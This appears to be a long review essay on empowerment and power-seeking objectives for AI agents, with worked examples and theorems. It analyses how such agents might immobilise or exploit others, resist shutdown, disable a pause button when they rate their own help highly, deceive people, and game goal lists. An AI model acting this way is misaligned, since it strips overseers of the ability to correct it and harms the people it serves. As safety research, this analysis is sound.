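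*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) extends this kind of result to Crafter, a survival game that is much harder than the block worlds. Early in training, its empowerment maximisers learn to make and use tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The tendency to reshape the world is therefore not limited to small simulations. It is still unclear whether the reshaping helps anyone else, since a house is useful to its owner partly because it keeps others out.

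Salge, Glackin and Polani left joint building to future work and expected it to be harder than the image of a hive suggests. Agents could help each other by improving distant parts of the world, but building something together would probably take attention, communication and some ability to predict one another. They also thought much would depend on how far other agents follow "cues or orders". Their paper introduces empowerment as the common theme behind drives such as accumulating money, staying healthy and "becoming a leader in a gang". A gang leader's options come largely from other people's obedience.

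### Power as an end

Many writers on AI risk expect agents with very different goals to seek some of the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these are useful for almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to win at chess would both do better with more computers. For an empowerment maximiser, the options that computers provide are the goal itself. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, matches the classic instrumental goals to intrinsic objectives and assigns both resource acquisition and freedom from interference to empowerment. Kapelko makes these matches by inspection and concedes that the definition of agency behind them has weak formal grounds, but these two are hard to dispute.

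Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied instrumental convergence mathematically, by proving which choices are optimal for most reward functions. Their agent lives in a world with finitely many states, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state. They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

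$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$ if its reward function were $R$, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front keeps the number finite for an agent that looks far ahead. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

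The main result concerns a choice between two sets of futures, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. If the rewards in any reward function are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Turner and colleagues prove one version of this result for keeping options open at any discount rate, and another for agents that maximise their average reward in the very long run. The long-run version applies to shutdown, which they model as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of nine other states, and all ten rewards were independent random draws, shutdown would be the best choice one time in ten.

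The theorems rest on strong assumptions. They cover finite, fully observable worlds and describe optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely reach in complicated environments. The two sets of futures have to match in the required way. "Most" means most shufflings of the rewards, each counted equally, although designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The theorems also don't cover harm to others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" seeking power disempowers others.

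An agent with an ordinary goal may also pass up power. Turner and colleagues construct a world in which one turn leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are random, the second turn is still optimal two times in three, because the first is a detour for most goals. An agent that maximised power for its own sake would always take the first turn.

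They give examples where their POWER differs from empowerment. Empowerment at a fixed horizon measures only the agent's control over where it could end up, so it can miss control over what happens on the way. In one example, it goes up and down depending on whether the horizon is an even or an odd number of steps. But the two measures agree in the cases that matter most here: both fall when the agent loses the ability to act, and both usually rise when it gains access to more of the world.

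### From theorems to catastrophe

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the step from these results to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the claim requires a wide range of agents to be likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. It isn't enough that power would help most agents achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

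This is a good objection to the general argument, but it doesn't help much with a pure empowerment maximiser, which has only one goal and so no scruples to compete with it. Thorstad also objects that counting shuffled reward functions reveals little about any particular agent. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her isn't lucky to have avoided all the worse values that are mathematically possible. That is true, but we don't need to guess an empowerment maximiser's values by counting, because its designer specified them. Thorstad also doubts that AIs would take a badly stated goal literally, since language models understand human morality well. But an empowerment maximiser could understand morality perfectly and still have no reason to act on it.

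Other parts of the critique do apply to empowerment maximisers. Avoiding shutdown is different from wanting to rule people, and an agent that could protect itself by moving away might do that instead. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans may reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with. An empowerment maximiser would have to take this loss into account, but it could keep people around for the options they provide without leaving them free.

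One of Thorstad's objections uses a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different counts of sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. By the counting argument, the agent would now enter Dreamland under most reward functions. Thorstad says that either this conclusion is implausible, in which case counting states was never a good guide to behaviour, or it is plausible and building a Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe.

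Dreamland might work for an empowerment maximiser. With 1,000 sheep counts that the agent's sensor could tell apart, it would offer $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, of one-step empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes a milder version, in which an empowerment-driven agent gets stuck playing with a controllable object that has many states. Such an agent is harmless, at least while nobody disturbs the object or needs the resources that keep it running, but it is also useless. Dreamland would also have to offer more empowerment than the agent could achieve outside it, so designers would have to keep enlarging it as the agent became more capable.

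### Another agent as noise or as an instrument

A small example shows how an empowerment maximiser would value someone else. Suppose agent A has a button that turns a lamp on or off, and A's sensor registers the lamp. With nobody else in the room, A has 1 bit of empowerment. Then B wanders in. B moves at random and, a quarter of the time, knocks the lamp into the opposite state from the one A chose. With $H(p)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, A's capacity is now

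$$1 - H(0.25) = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

A still gets its intended result three times in four, but it has lost about four-fifths of its empowerment. Immobilising B restores A's empowerment to one bit.

Suppose there is also a switch that only B can reach. A can see its position and signal to B how to set it. If B always obeys, A gains another bit. If B obeys three times in four, the switch is a noisy channel like the lamp, and A gains 0.19 bits. The table assumes that B's mistakes with the lamp and the switch are independent.

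| B's situation | Lamp | Switch | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, disturbs the lamp, ignores A's signals | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Free, disturbs the lamp, complies three times in four | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Immobilised | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Stays away from the lamp, complies three times in four | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 1.19 bits |
| Stays away from the lamp, always obeys | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

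A would rather immobilise B than leave B free if B is fairly helpful but somewhat clumsy. If B makes mistakes equally often with the lamp and the switch, B has to get both right about 89% of the time before A does better with B free. A would most like B to be completely obedient. A's objective doesn't include B's own options, so the table has no column for them. A also doesn't care whether B complies out of friendship, for wages or out of fear, except where this affects B's reliability or what A must give up to get B to comply.

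Strictly speaking, A values predictability more than obedience. If B always did the opposite of what A signalled, B would still be worth a full bit, since A could signal the opposite of what it wanted. If B knocked the lamp over on a schedule that A knew, A could allow for it and lose nothing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* similarly notes that other agents usually disrupt an agent's control, but that the agent's empowerment can stay high if the others are very regular or "submissive".

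In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated the noise part of this example. Two round agents shared a flat surface, and the first headed towards the second. The researchers calculated the first agent's four-step empowerment when the second turned at random, moved in a known straight line or stayed fixed in place. A possible collision reduced empowerment substantially when the second agent turned at random, but barely reduced it in the other two cases. When the first agent steered to maximise its empowerment, it avoided the random mover on all but three of the paths shown. It ran into the predictable one on most paths, because collisions did no damage in this model.

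A collision can even help the first agent. Overlapping agents push each other apart like compressed springs, and the extra speed lets the first agent reach more places, especially if it can predict where the push will send it. This is a small example of one agent using another as an instrument. The first agent's considerate behaviour towards the random mover also depends on its abilities. It could steer only itself, so it could get rid of the noise only by keeping away. An agent that could tie the other one down could also have removed the noise by doing that.

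### When self-interest leads to good treatment

Two agents that each selfishly maximise their own empowerment do not always conflict. Salge and colleagues report in their review of empowerment that the outcome depends heavily on the scenario. In some scenarios, one agent can gain only if the other loses. In others, both end up with high empowerment, or they settle into something like a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds its method around such an equilibrium, with every agent treating the others' actions as noise. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, as in a social dilemma. When the review appeared, nobody had fully classified the scenarios, but the example of A and B shows what must be true for B to be safe.

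B is safer if it is strong enough to fight back. Suppose that A's attempt to immobilise B succeeds with probability $q$, and that otherwise B immobilises A and leaves it with nothing. If A has only the lamp, it compares an expected $q$ bits with the 0.19 it has now, and will attack if it has a one-in-five chance of winning. If A also has 20 bits of other options to lose, it compares 21$q$ bits with 20.19 and attacks only if its chance of winning is above 96%. So B is fairly safe from an opponent of similar strength that has many other options. But a more capable A is also more likely to win, and once $q$ is close to 1, B's ability to fight back no longer protects it.

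A may also lose more empowerment by controlling B than it gains. Immobilising B gains A 0.81 bits, so A would leave B alone if it had to stand guard and give up another device worth a full bit, but not if a lock that took few resources were enough. As an agent becomes more capable, guards, locks and surveillance take up a smaller share of its resources, so this protection tends to weaken too.

Mutual dependence gives A a positive reason to keep B in good condition. If B works the switch reliably only when rested and fed, A will provide rest and food as long as it gains more from the reliability than it gives up. But A has no reason to provide more, or to provide anything once it can build a machine to work the switch. The kind of dependence also matters. The review describes grid worlds by Philippe Capdepuy in which agents' sensors register only how many other agents are in each direction.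 In empty space nothing an agent does changes its readings, so the agents stay close together, but far enough apart to move. They form elaborate structures without concern for one another. Each agent needs neighbours for its sensors to register, but the sensors would register a permanently immobile neighbour just as well.

Repeated dealings can help in two ways. First, if A expects to meet B again, B can later reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. This works only if the punishment falls within A's planning horizon, because an agent that looks 15 steps ahead takes no account of retaliation on the sixteenth. More capable agents may plan further ahead and so give the threat more weight, but a weaker B also has less to threaten them with. Second, Salge, Glackin and Polani speculate that spending time with an unpredictable agent could help in the long run, because learning to predict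 it would raise empowerment in later meetings.

Distance also protects B, since agents that can't affect each other have no reason to fight. The essay *lower stakes alignment scenario* describes an AI confined to one half of the universe, with people in the other half. Even an AI with bad goals would have no general reason to seek power over them, because the danger depends on the structure of the environment as well as on the agent. This protection lasts only as long as the separation, and an agent that seeks more options has a reason to extend its reach.

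Of the changes listed, only better prediction clearly makes B less of a nuisance as A becomes more capable. If A could foresee all of B's movements, it would lose no empowerment to noise from B and would have no reason to lock B up to prevent that noise. A would still compete with B for anything they both needed. It would also know which signals, rewards and threats make B comply, so it could use B more easily.

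## The theory of agents that maximise other people's empowerment

An agent that cares only about its own options protects other people's options only when it benefits from doing so. An obvious remedy is to make other people's options its goal. The designer then doesn't have to find out what people want, because almost anything a person might want is easier to get with more money, better health and more freedom. The main difficulty is that the formula for empowerment counts options whether or not anyone has a use for them.

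### The case for maximising people's options

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. A real robot can't follow them without knowing what a word like "harm" means. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose quantities that a robot can compute instead. The robot maintains its own empowerment, which gives it a reason not to break itself. It also maintains the empowerment of the person it works with, because injury reduces that person's options and death removes them all. Finally, it responds to the person's actions, so that the person can get things done through it. The robot doesn't need an explicit understanding of language or human conventions for this, and the same approach can apply to robots with very different bodies. The approach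 also discourages overprotection, since locking its owner indoors would prevent many accidents but greatly reduce the owner's empowerment.

Asimov ranked his laws, so his robots had to sacrifice themselves for people. Empowerment is measured in bits, which have no such ranking until someone decides how much of the robot's empowerment to give up for each bit of the person's. Salge and Polani's proof-of-principle scenarios show that a designer can write these ideas down as formulas, but not that a much more capable robot would be safe if it followed those formulas.

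Jacob Cannell makes a far more ambitious claim in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us". The argument turns instrumental convergence, usually a reason to fear AI, into a reason for hope. If agents with very different goals all benefit from power, then an AI that gives people power helps them whatever their goals are, even if those goals change. In a reply to a commenter, Cannell puts this as a formula:

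$$\lim_{\beta\to 1} f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t P(w_t)\Big) \approx f\Big(\sum_t \beta^t V(w_t)\Big).$$

Here $V(w_t)$ is the value a person places on the state of the world at time $t$, $P(w_t)$ is the person's power in that state, and $f$ stands for planning. The discount $\beta$ is close to 1 for a patient planner. So the claim is that a sufficiently patient planner would do about the same things whether it aimed to increase people's power or to give them what they value.

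Cannell attributes this to theorems about instrumental convergence, but Turner and colleagues' theorems are weaker and allow for agents that do best by passing up power. Plans for different goals also eventually diverge. Savings help both someone who wants to write a novel and someone who wants to raise children, but at some point the first has to write and the second has to have children.

The essay also argues that at least one of four things must be true: agents in realistic environments don't converge on seeking empowerment, empowerment isn't a useful drive for an advanced AI, such an AI won't learn models of itself and others, or an altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three hard to believe and so accepts the fourth. As one commenter replied, all four could be false. An AI could model people very well and find empowerment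 useful for itself while its designers still lacked an adequate formula for what counts as a person's options.

### Spending and giving up options

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the essay, argues that an AI that wants people to be powerful would oppose their using that power, because they might use it up. Money spent on dinner, for example, can't buy anything else. The AI would prefer to persuade or rewrite people into wanting power for its own sake. Steiner compares this to rivers that all run into the same ocean, since an ordinary person and a sadist would lose their original desires and end up wanting the same thing.

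Cannell agrees that an AI that maximised only long-term empowerment would always save $100 rather than spend it on a meal, but thinks most apparent spending is really an exchange. An evening out with friends turns money into social ties, and a trip in a deep-sea submarine turns it into knowledge and a good story. Only a few pleasures, such as an expensive meal alone at home, use up empowerment and give none back. To allow for those, Cannell would have the AI learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why the title includes "almost".

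This is a large concession, since the AI would need to learn human values after all. Someone would also have to decide where the long term begins. One commenter points out that an AI with a short cutoff would be short-sighted and an AI with a long one would never let people spend their money. Dividing the long term from the short term also solves less than it seems to, because an AI that guards someone's savings for the sake of the next thirty years will have the same reason to guard them next year. Cannell suggests that the AI could instead discount the future as much as people do, but warns that too much discounting breaks the convergence on which the argument depends.

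People also give up options on purpose. The same commenter mentions environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree, and argues that people sometimes want to commit to a decision and its consequences. The commenter also cites an assistant for a spacecraft-landing game, which kept the craft hovering when empowerment had too much weight in its objective. Cannell replies that the game is too short to be a fair test, because a pilot with limited fuel and years of life after landing would keep the most options by landing safely. That is probably right about the spacecraft, but it doesn't explain the protesters' choice, since they may never get their lost options back in another form.

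JenniferRM, another commenter, asks what such an AI would do if someone decided to die after 500 years of a rich life. Cannell says that an AI devoted solely to that person's empowerment would never want them to give up, and sees this as an advantage of the proposal. In Cannell's example, Bob is happy until a cosmic ray gives him a tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the tumour, Bob would want the AI to step in, and once he had it he would probably accept a cure. The example is convincing because a tumour caused Bob's wish to die, but not every settled decision to die has such a cause. Another commenter notes that several countries allow euthanasia.

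JenniferRM argues more broadly that an AI that opposes a fall to zero in people's empowerment also opposes every smaller fall, so people would need a way to overrule it in ordinary matters. Cannell replies that the AI would want to give people power over itself. But the formula gives it that reason only if people won't use the power to reduce their own options, and they would need to overrule it when they want to do just that. Early good behaviour wouldn't show that the AI would give people this power. Cannell expects both altruistic and selfish AIs to start by increasing their own power, which would make them very hard to tell apart by what they say or do. Cannell would test them in simulated worlds and inspect their internal workings.

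### Changing people, and choosing whom to empower

A person's mind limits what they can do, which gives an AI that maximises their empowerment a reason to change it. One commenter compares two plans. In the first, the AI makes money on Monday and hands it over on Tuesday. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, and from Tuesday the person makes the money. The commenter doesn't see how the formula would distinguish the good plan from the bad one. Cannell replies that a superhuman AI would make money faster than any brainwashed human could, so it would choose the first plan. That protects people only while the AI does the work better than an altered person would. Cannell expects people's minds to become the limit eventually, and thinks the changes an AI then made would probably be in their long-term interest.

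Cannell adds that the AI must preserve a person's identity, since otherwise there would be nobody left to empower. Steiner answers that identity then works only as a constraint, so the AI would still have a reason to change everything about the person that the constraint allowed.

It is also unclear whose empowerment should count. Cannell answers "Maybe yes" when asked whether the AI would include animals, aliens or dead people, and says this depends on how broadly the AI recognises agents. Cannell says that an AI that served a fixed set of people might try to end human reproduction, while one that served humanity in general would have less reason to. Cannell isn't sure how to combine the empowerment of a large group, but suggests that treating the group as one coordinated agent might be enough.

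Maximising a group's joint empowerment does not necessarily protect each member's. Suppose there are two on/off switches. If Ann and Ben control one each, together they can choose among four outcomes, which gives the pair 2 bits of empowerment. If Ann controls both and Ben controls nothing, the pair still has 2 bits. An AI that maximised only the pair's empowerment would therefore have no reason to avoid giving Ben's switch to Ann.

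### Influence, revelation and attainment

Another commenter suggests that the AI could get a high score by forcing someone to sit in front of a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's actions would determine the outcome, but they would be unlikely to get a world they liked.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove theorems about worries of this kind. In their model, a robot and a person act at the same time for a limited number of steps. The person has one of $N$ possible goals, and the robot can't see which. The robot follows a fixed rule that depends only on the state of the world. Together, their actions produce a trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of world states. Three quantities describe the person's situation.

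**Empowerment**, $\mathfrak{E}(s)$, is the most information that the person's actions could carry into the trajectory. It doesn't involve the person's goal at all.

**Goal revelation** is what an observer who watches the trajectory learns, on average, about the person's goal $G$:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s).$$

If all $N$ goals are equally likely, revelation can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits. It is zero if the person would act the same way whatever they wanted, or if nothing they do makes a difference.

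**Goal attainment** starts from the person's capability $C_g$, which is the chance that they would reach a given goal $g$ if they tried. If the designer includes a discount, later goals score lower.

The main theorem links the three:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

The floor $B(s)$ comes from attainment. Suppose that no trajectory satisfies two goals at once. An observer can then guess the person's goal by looking at which goal came true, and the guess will be right at least as often as the person succeeds. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts a low error rate into a minimum amount of information. With no discount and an average failure rate of $p$, it gives

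$$B = \log_2 N - h(p) - p\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. (If people fail as often as random guessing would, or more often, the floor is zero.) For example, someone with two possible goals who succeeds 90% of the time reveals at least $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. If every failure ends in the same way whatever the goal was, the true figure is 0.9 bits.

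A goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the actions carry into it, $I(A\to\xi \mid s)$. This quantity is the person's effective empowerment, which can't exceed their empowerment. The arrow means that it counts only the influence of actions on later states, which matters because people also react to what they see.

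So someone who can reliably attain their goals must also have a certain amount of revelation and of empowerment. An AI that maximises empowerment relies on the converse, that high empowerment implies being able to reliably attain goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this does not follow.

### Influence over things nobody wants

Suppose a robot can give a person one of two devices. One is a panel that displays any of 1,024 patterns of lights, none of which the person cares about. The other has four buttons, each of which achieves one of the person's four possible goals. The panel offers $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits of empowerment and the buttons offer $\log_2 4 = 2$. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment gives them the panel, and the person can't achieve any of their goals.

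Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for a family of environments. In one of them, a person has four goals and three steps. The robot can let the person use a board of seven switches, which gives them 9 bits of empowerment, or enter four rooms that correspond to their goals, which gives them 3.70 bits. With more switches and more steps, the gap grows without limit. The person could use the board to signal which room they want, but four goals can produce at most 2 bits of revelation.

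Constructed examples prove only that a failure is possible, but there is reason to expect this one outside the examples too. The paper points out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, so most of what anyone could influence in a detailed world is irrelevant to people's goals. A designer could leave the dust out of the robot's description of the world, but would then be deciding what matters to people. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids the problem only by assuming that goals are evenly spread. Under that assumption, each of the 1,024 patterns is as likely to be someone's goal as any other outcome, so giving a person the panel helps them a great deal.

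The paper also compares the measures in 50,000 random situations, where the person has eight actions and five outcomes. Every outcome is a possible goal, which favours empowerment. On average, the person has 0.585 bits of empowerment, of which 0.497 become revelation. The same situation has both the most empowerment and the most revelation in only 57.8% of worlds, which contain 50 situations each. Still, the situation with the most revelation has, on average, more empowerment than about 98% of the others. Empowerment is therefore a fair proxy for revelation in worlds where every outcome matters to someone, but an unreliable one elsewhere.

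### Outcomes that match the wrong goals

Maximising revelation would not fix the panel problem, even though the panel's revelation is zero, because revelation can be high when a person never achieves their goal. Suppose someone rewires the four buttons so that the first achieves the second goal, the second achieves the third, the third the fourth and the fourth the first. The person presses the button that used to work and always gets the wrong result. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out the goal from the outcome every time, so revelation stays at 2 bits.

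| Device | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel with 1,024 patterns | 10 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Four working buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Four rewired buttons | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0% |

The same failure occurs with any measure that doesn't change when the goals swap labels. The theorem assumes that the person keeps behaving as before. In practice, someone who noticed the pattern could learn the new wiring and get what they wanted, so the failure is worst when the interface is complicated, the outcomes arrive late or the robot keeps changing the wiring.

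Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor deployed systems. If $\bar P$ is the fraction of attempts in which people get what they were trying for, and $q$ is the fraction of possible goals that a typical outcome satisfies, then revelation is at least

$$\bar P\log_2\frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

With four goals, one satisfied at a time, $q$ is 0.25, and a success rate of 90% guarantees at least 1.37 bits. Unlike $B$, this floor still holds when a single outcome can satisfy several goals. But the rewired buttons, which never satisfy the person's goal, also score 0.415 bits, because the floor is positive whenever the success rate differs from the 25% expected by chance. An operator therefore has to check whether $\bar P$ is above or below $q$. The paper recommends the figure only for monitoring, because a system rewarded for raising it would corrupt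 the measurement.

### Counting the goals a person can attain

If guarantees come only from attainment, a designer could build the objective on attainment directly. Jobst Heitzig, who co-wrote the revelation results, and Ram Potham do this in two papers, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their robot considers a wide range of goals a person might have, instead of trying to learn what that particular person wants, and uses a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal.

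A goal $g$ is a set of states that the person might want to reach. The person's capability for it is 1 if the world is already in one of those states, 0 if the process has ended without reaching one, and otherwise

$$C_g(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

the average capability at the next step, reduced slightly by a discount $\gamma$ for the delay. Individual power adds up the capabilities after raising each to a power $\zeta$ above 1:

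$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements. For example, renaming the goals or adding an unreachable one mustn't change a person's measured power, and power in two unrelated activities must add up. They suggest $\zeta = 2$, which gives a person $\log_2 k$ bits of power for full control over $k$ outcomes and $-\log_2 k$ bits if one of the $k$ happens at random.

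If a person has two buttons, each guaranteed to produce its own outcome, they have two capabilities of 1. Ignoring the discount, their power is $\log_2(1^2+1^2) = 1$ bit. If each button instead leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, so that there are four in all, the person can reach any of the four with a probability of one half, and their power is $\log_2(4\times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the person still determines which pair the outcome comes from. The new measure is based on the view that people want a particular outcome and not just some influence over it.

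The exponent also rewards the robot for making easy goals easier at the expense of hard ones, which is bad for anyone whose real goal is a hard one. If a person has a 50% chance of reaching each of two goals, the sum is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. If the robot makes the first goal easier and the second harder, so that the chances are 90% and 10%, the sum rises to 0.82.

To combine the power of several people, the robot uses

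$$P_{\text{all}} = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h},$$

where $h$ runs over people and a larger $\xi$ means a stronger aversion to inequality. With $\xi = 1$, if Ann and Ben have 2 bits each, the sum is $\tfrac14+\tfrac14$ and the total is 1 bit. If Ann has 10 bits and Ben has none, the sum is slightly above 1 and the total slightly below 0. So the robot prefers the equal arrangement, although the bits simply added together would favour the other by 10 to 4.

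Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ in the 2025 paper to protect a person's last binary choice. If Ann and Ben each have 1 bit, no gain for Ann can make up for Ben losing his. But this protects Ben only against gains to one other person. With three people at 1 bit each, taking Ben's bit and raising the other two to 3 bits improves the total from −0.58 to −0.32. The 2026 paper gives the general rule that gains to $k$ other people who start at 1 bit can't outweigh the loss if $k \le 2^{\xi}-1$. Protecting one person against gains to eight billion others would require a $\xi$ of about 33. At that setting, the robot's objective would depend almost entirely on the power of the least powerful people.

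The last step combines the totals over time and over uncertain futures:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P_{\text{all}}(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\Big].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount. A positive $\eta$ penalises an uneven distribution over time, and a positive $\rho$ penalises risk. For a single moment with both set to 1, a certain total of 2 bits scores 2, while a coin toss between 0 and 4 bits scores 0.91. The robot then maximises $L$ "softly", choosing better actions more often but not always. Heitzig and Potham want this because the formula will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised it without restraint might sacrifice those aspects completely.

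### How such a robot would behave

The predictions come mostly from small models that Heitzig and Potham solve by hand. Several of them are attractive. The robot would make binding commitments, for example by labelling its buttons truthfully, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would also tend to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, and would usually divide resources equally. Heitzig and Potham also trained a robot in one small grid world, where it learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and get out of a person's way.

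The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount is 1% per step, the person's capability is 0.89 when the robot obeys at once. Asking once raises this to 0.96, but if the robot asks twice, the delay cancels the small further gain. (In the 2025 paper the robot asks twice, but under the formula in the 2026 paper it is better to ask once.) A robot that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the formula for empowerment doesn't account for human error.

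The robot would also limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they choose from a long menu. In the model, the best menu has about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. Heitzig and Potham say that this avoids overwhelming people, but the limit can still be high. With $\beta_h = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, the robot offers 19 options, and the person gets the one they want only 53% of the time, compared with 95% if it offered two.

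The prediction about switching the robot off is more worrying. The robot would probably let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive them of its help. It would disable the pause button as well if it thought its help was valuable enough. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1 and a far-sighted robot, the formula gives a simple condition for leaving the pause button on:

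$$p\,(2^d - 1) < 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the time that the robot expects to spend paused and $d$ is what its help is worth in bits. If its help is worth 3 bits, it accepts being paused up to a seventh of the time, but if its help is worth 10 bits, it accepts less than a thousandth. Heitzig and Potham's own example has a much more lenient threshold of about one in eleven for a gain of 10 bits, but their calculation raises the number of bits to a power where their formula raises 2 to the number of bits. In both versions, the more useful a robot believes it is, the less willing it is to be paused. That belief might be wrong, and correcting it is one of the main reasons to pause a robot.

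According to Heitzig and Potham, the robot might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it serves, for example by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether such behaviour is undesirable, since the robot would do these things only when they increased its measure of human power. They call for independent researchers to look for failures in the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

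They also warn about wishful thinking, which can occur because the robot calculates people's capabilities from its own model of how they behave. If the model overestimates their abilities, they look powerful even though the robot hasn't helped them. The revelation results have the same weakness, because their guarantees apply to real people only as far as the model of them is accurate.

### Gaming the list of goals

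The measure depends heavily on which goals are on the list and how finely the list divides them. Suppose that a list contains 1,000 goals of the form "watch this particular film" and one goal of leaving the house. Someone who can do all of these has $\log_2 1001$ bits of power. If the robot locks the front door, they have $\log_2 1000$, a loss of 0.0014 bits. Adding one more film that they can watch to the list would make up for this loss.

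Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger. Some goals come in many more variations than others, they note, which can distort the measure by accident or through manipulation, and training could produce a convenient list of goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot that maximises attainment can manipulate the choice of goals. A robot with any influence over the list could raise its score by splitting goals that people can already attain into several, without helping anyone.

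One remedy in the 2026 paper is to drop the separate list of goals and treat every possible state of the world as a goal. The robot then has no list to edit, but the problem with the panel of lights returns. Each of the panel's 1,024 patterns is a state and therefore a goal, so for a person who never presses the wrong button, the panel is again worth about 10 bits and the four useful buttons about 2. The result also depends on how finely the robot's model distinguishes states, and Heitzig and Potham name that choice as another possible source of error.

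They also suggest weighting each goal by how likely people are to have it and updating the weights as the robot learns. The panel would then be nearly worthless if almost nobody wants a particular pattern of lights, and locking the door would be a serious loss if people often want to leave the house. But the robot would have to learn what people want, which the proposal was originally meant to avoid.

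## Simulations of agents that pursue only their own options

In theory, an agent that maximises its own options might dominate its neighbours, leave them alone or make use of them, depending on how strong each agent is and how they affect one another. Researchers can set these conditions in a simulation and observe the results. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Shah, Polani and colleagues, does this for a pair of agents and for a flock. It also includes agents that maximise another agent's empowerment, so we can see the effect of changing only whose empowerment is maximised.

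### One agent's signal as another's noise

Shah and colleagues model a group of agents as an interference channel, a telecommunications concept in which several senders transmit at once, each to its own receiver. If two couples are talking in the same room, each speaker's words are signal to one listener and noise to the other. In the simulation, each agent is a sender and its own later state is the receiver, while the other agents' actions reach its sensor as noise.

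When each agent's action is a single number, A's empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_A = \tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{P_A}{\sigma^2 + c\,P_B}\right).$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are power budgets, which limit how forcefully each agent can act on average, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the sensor itself, and $c$ is the share of B's power that reaches A's sensor. In an invented example, suppose A has a budget of 15, B has a budget of 3, and the sensor noise is 1. If the two can't affect each other, A has 2 bits of empowerment and B has 1. If a fifth of each one's power reaches the other, A, the stronger agent, loses about a sixth of its empowerment and falls to 1.69 bits, while B loses 60% and falls to 0.40.

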